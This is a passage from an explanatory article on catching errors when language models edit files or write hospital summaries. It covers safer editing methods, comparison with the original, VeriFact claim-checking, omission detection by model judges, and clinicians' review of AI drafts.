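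The original study included a test in which four GPT models could use basic tools to read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse than without tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". He is right that a model retyping a whole file can damage any line of it. None of the tools was designed to replace a single passage, but the models could have done this with Python code, and GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits using only code. Better tools might well have helped, but the experiment can't show by how much.

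Editing in place has its own risks. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares three ways for a model to make a small change to a software configuration file:

- The model rewrites the whole file. A leading model did this correctly 97.6% of the time, but on 6 of 83 tasks it succeeded in some runs and damaged the file in others.
- The model writes a *diff*, a list of lines to remove and add. Of the diffs that a tolerant program managed to apply, 14% to 20% gave a wrong result with no error message.
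- The model names one setting and its new value, and an ordinary program makes the change. This worked in all 415 runs.

The third method is the safest because the model writes none of the file. The same approach would work for much of the ledger example. The model could assign a category to each entry, and a program could copy the entry into the file for its category. The model might still categorize the train ticket as software, but it couldn't lose the entry or change the price.

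### Comparing each version with the original

Singh and Pawar's handover checks relied on knowing the right answers, which an office usually doesn't have. But for an edit, a saved copy of the original provides the right answers for everything that was supposed to stay the same. After the ledger is reassembled, a simple program can compare it with the original entry by entry and report the missing ticket.

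It helps to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. If a check misses the ticket's removal, every later version will lack the ticket, and comparing consecutive versions will never reveal the loss. A comparison with the original can, because the original still contains the ticket. As intended changes build up, the document will differ from the original in many places, so whoever compares them also needs a record of the changes people asked for.

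Version control software keeps old copies and combines changes, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't check whether the user wanted those changes. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three models edit documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and planted faults, such as deleting a passage the user wanted to keep. The version control program Git, which checks whether changes overlap, merged the edits without a conflict in 176 of 180 runs, but 123 planted faults got through.

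In RevGuard, a model turns the user's request into limits on which files may change, how many lines may change, and which passages must be kept. A program ties these limits to one saved version and rejects any edit that breaks them. No planted fault got through, and the models completed 151 or 161 of the 180 tasks, depending on whether a second model reviewed the limits, compared with 53 when they used Git. The planted faults were mostly the kind these limits were designed to stop, so the system would probably do worse on ordinary mistakes. For example, it would accept a wrong number in a line that the model was allowed to change.

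*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts that makes one small change, runs a mechanical check, and, if the check fails, returns to the last version that passed. This is a sensible routine for any document with a reliable check. But the last version that passed may contain errors the check can't detect, which is another reason to keep the original.

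## Checking generated hospital summaries against the patient's record

A hospital summary is harder to check than an edited ledger, which a program can compare with the saved original line by line. The summary condenses hundreds of sentences by many people and rewords nearly all of them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a summary into single statements and checks each one against the patient's record. The final version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025.

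FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) applied the same basic idea a few years earlier, splitting model-written biographies into short facts and measuring how many of them Wikipedia supported. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checked claims against hospital databases. To check a claim that a patient had received a vasodilator, the system wrote a database query and found nitroprusside, a drug of that type. VeriFact instead searches the free text of doctors' and nurses' notes, which is more likely than a database to explain why clinicians did something.

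### One statement from start to finish

One of the summaries in the VeriFact paper describes a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. A model wrote, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means putting a breathing tube into the windpipe. VeriFact checks the sentence in three steps:

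1. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) splits the summary into single claims, including "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It has already split the notes in the patient's record in the same way.
2. A search finds the lines in the record closest to the claim, by meaning and by shared words. It keeps up to 50 of them, each with its date and the kind of note it came from.
3. The language model reads the claim beside those lines and chooses a label. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention it.

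The model labeled the claim "Not Supported" because the retrieved nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated the man for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The shock and the breathing tube were both real, so searching the record for either one would not have revealed the error. Only the link between them was false, and it could lead the next doctor to think the shock had left the man unable to breathe on his own.

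VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 claims in this summary "Supported". It rejected a claim that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because none of the lines retrieved from his record mentioned it. But the model receives only the retrieved lines, so its verdict doesn't show whether a diagnosis is missing from the record or the search failed to find it.

### How well it agrees with clinicians

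Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used the doctor's original summary and a new one written by Llama. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label was used. When all three disagreed, further clinicians settled the label. The dataset released to match the published paper contains 13,070 statements (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

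Fox and colleagues, citing the published paper, report that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 93.2% of the statements in model-written summaries. The preprint has slightly lower figures and allows a comparison with clinicians. The third column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

| Model-written summaries | Two clinicians agreed | Estimated accuracy of one clinician | VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels |
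|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

The preprint concludes that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician at this task. That isn't a fair comparison, because it sets VeriFact against a majority verdict and each clinician against one other clinician, who also makes mistakes. If each clinician chooses the right label with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree about

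*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

of the time. Agreement of 88.5% then implies that *q* is about 94%. By this estimate, VeriFact is about as accurate as one clinician on whole sentences and less accurate on single claims. That is still impressive for an old model that anyone can download.

High overall agreement also says little about how many errors a checker catches, since most statements in the model-written summaries were supported.

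The clinicians' labels are least reliable for statements marked as errors. When at least one of the three clinicians chose "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so the clinicians can rarely have been unanimous that a statement was wrong.

### Statements that VeriFact gets wrong

VeriFact often labels a statement "Not Supported" where clinicians label it "Not Addressed". Combining the two labels raised its agreement with clinicians on summaries written by doctors by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%. Those doctors had talked to the patients and read ward notes that the dataset lacks, so much of what they wrote was missing from the record VeriFact searched. A doctor who improves a draft by adding something the patient said at the bedside could therefore trigger a false alarm.

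Other mistakes come from the search. Labels became more accurate as the researchers raised the number of retrieved lines from 5 to 50, and accuracy was still rising when they reached their hardware's limit. Changing the order of the lines or the way dates appeared made little difference, which suggests that the model made little use of chronology. It might accept a statement that a patient takes a drug because an old note says so, even if a newer note records that the patient stopped.

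Splitting the text into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, an area that scan can't examine. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary widely at this step. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct. Llama 3 extracted fewer facts and did so inconsistently, and any claim a model drops while splitting is never checked.

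### When the record is wrong

VeriFact treats the record as the truth, so it would label the clerk's false penicillin allergy "Supported". Chung and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that an error can remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one. Copying makes the problem worse, because if staff paste the allergy into five later notes, the search can return six supporting lines that all come from one mistake on a form.

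Errors in notes written by people may be common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

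These averages probably overstate the number of mistakes. No person confirmed the discrepancies, and most of those in the British notes were missing facts, some of which a doctor may have had good reason to leave out. Missing facts also can't give false support to a summary the way wrong or overconfident statements can. The consultations used actors or simulated patients, so the result may not apply to real hospital records.

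AI tools are now adding their own errors to records. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when another model reads those errors. Using 300 hospital admissions, they had one model add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to a note. A second model then summarised the stay.

The planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. Other summarising models repeated it between 2.5% and 31.2% of the time. They almost always kept the cautious wording, but a diagnosis described as possible can still lead to tests. A clinician on the team judged that only 14 of 24 sampled additions were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment.

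Standard quality scores did not change noticeably when the planted diagnosis appeared. Claim checking would probably miss the diagnosis too, because the altered note supports it.

### What the summary leaves out

VeriFact starts from the statements in a summary, so it can't find a fact that the summary leaves out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented or unsupported statements.

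Fox and colleagues found that a second model can hardly tell whether a generated document leaves out anything important, even when it is also shown the source. They took complete notes of consultations and made altered copies, each with one fact removed, added or changed. A model then scored each note against the transcript. Guessing would give the altered copy the lower score half the time.

Across eight versions of the judge, the altered copy scored lower than the unaltered one 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or changed content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap. In practice, a judge has no complete copy to compare with, which makes the task harder. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due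 to chance.

The likely reason is that the judge can look up a false statement in the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. Asking about completeness, averaging eight answers and having software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. When the researchers reworded the instructions for their company's own judge, telling it to report significant omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes with an omission instead of 13.1%. The share of complete notes it wrongly flagged did not rise, but at 12.1% it was just over the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues consider usable.

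### Turning an omission into a question

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaced the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

| | Separate steps | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
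| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The version with separate steps lists about 38 facts without access to the note, grades how serious each one is, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. An average score would make that omission easy to miss, because one missing fact in 38 lowers the score by less than 3 percentage points.

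Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. An ordinary judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of the pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. The figure rose to 79% when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact.

The test may favour this method, because the researchers also used lists of facts to build the test notes. They point out that a different fact-listing method, with its own prompts, did about as well. A physician sided with the separate-steps version on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge. But that physician co-wrote the study, and nobody outside the team has reviewed the judges' decisions.

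Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else, such as when a finding was no longer listed under "examination" but still appeared under "plan". The separate-steps version flagged none of 57 such notes, and the long prompt flagged four. These omissions are less harmful because someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact, but a reader who goes straight to the examination section will miss it.

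Both methods also produced many more false alarms on 261 notes written by commercial scribes. The separate-steps version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error, while the long prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict reviewers had not confirmed. Even so, a clinic would need to adjust the threshold on its own notes. When the researchers did this for the long prompt, its figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%.

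### Learning what doctors usually include

A hospital stay produces far more text than one consultation. The 5,000 admissions in Lin and colleagues' study averaged about 580 sentences each, and most of them didn't belong in a summary. The researchers trained a small model on doctors' past summaries to predict which sentences a doctor would include. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether the generated summary covers them.

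Two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions the system ranked highest for each of 25 patients. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 per patient, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked a language model to judge importance. The check took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the model.

These results include any omission that either clinician confirmed, which is a generous standard. The method learns doctors' habits along with their judgement. If a hospital's doctors rarely mention a drug's side effects in their summaries, the system will learn to treat those side effects as unimportant.

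### Doctors reading fluent drafts

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to review the draft. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

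At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. The study also doesn't show how often they would have made similar mistakes in their own replies. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and doctors might pay even less attention if errors were rarer. Fox and colleagues note that these doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people don't seem to share the models' particular difficulty with noticing omissions.

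Software that flags possible omissions may help. In *CARE* (2026), Bedi and colleagues asked three clinicians to compare generated summaries with their sources. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With the software's flags, the reported figure rose to 79.0%. But the share that clinicians found themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the gain seems to come from counting omissions that the software had flagged, and the study didn't record whether clinicians accepted each flag. All three clinicians were also co-authors.

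It is also unclear how much time AI drafts save once someone has read them properly. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and wrote longer messages. *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages and found that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

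Checking every statement thoroughly takes far longer. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 judgements, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, a clinician would need about 73 minutes to check the 30 claims about the man with the infected bile duct. Clinicians won't spend that long on a routine summary, so "a clinician reviews the draft" usually means a much lighter check.

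### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking, as in VeriFact | Statements that the record contradicts or doesn't mention | Omissions, and errors already in the record | Several model calls per summary and access to the full record |
| Links to the source passage | Misread or distorted statements, if the reader opens the link | Omissions, and errors in the source | Little computing, but the reader's time |
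| A second model that reads the whole document | Much of the added or altered content | Most omissions, and errors in the source | $0.004 to $0.035 per note in Fox and colleagues' tests |
| A list of facts to look for | Some omissions | Facts repeated elsewhere, much invented content, and errors in the source | $0.03 to $0.45 per document |
| Independent records | Errors in the patient's main record | Facts that no other source contains | Access to the other source, and someone to settle conflicts |
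| Human review | Potentially any error | Most of the planted errors in Biro and colleagues' study | From a quick read to over an hour per summary |

Claim checking and a list of facts work best together because each catches the errors the other is most likely to miss. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the method that looked for missing facts was much worse than an ordinary judge at noticing added or altered content. The long prompt detected both kinds of error well, but it returned only a score, so a doctor would have to search the whole note for the problem.

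Linking each claim to the relevant passages in the record may be the easiest improvement, since VeriFact already retrieves the passages it uses. A doctor who saw the nursing note beside the claim about septic shock could spot the mistake in seconds. There seems to be no published trial of how many more errors clinicians catch with such links, and a low share of ChatGPT users say they open links, so clinicians may not open these either.

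Staff could catch an error in the record itself, such as the false allergy, by asking the patient what happened or by consulting a pharmacy's list of past prescriptions, which might show that the patient has taken amoxicillin several times. Checking every statement this way would be impractical, but a hospital could do it for allergies and current medicines, where a single error can do the most harm.
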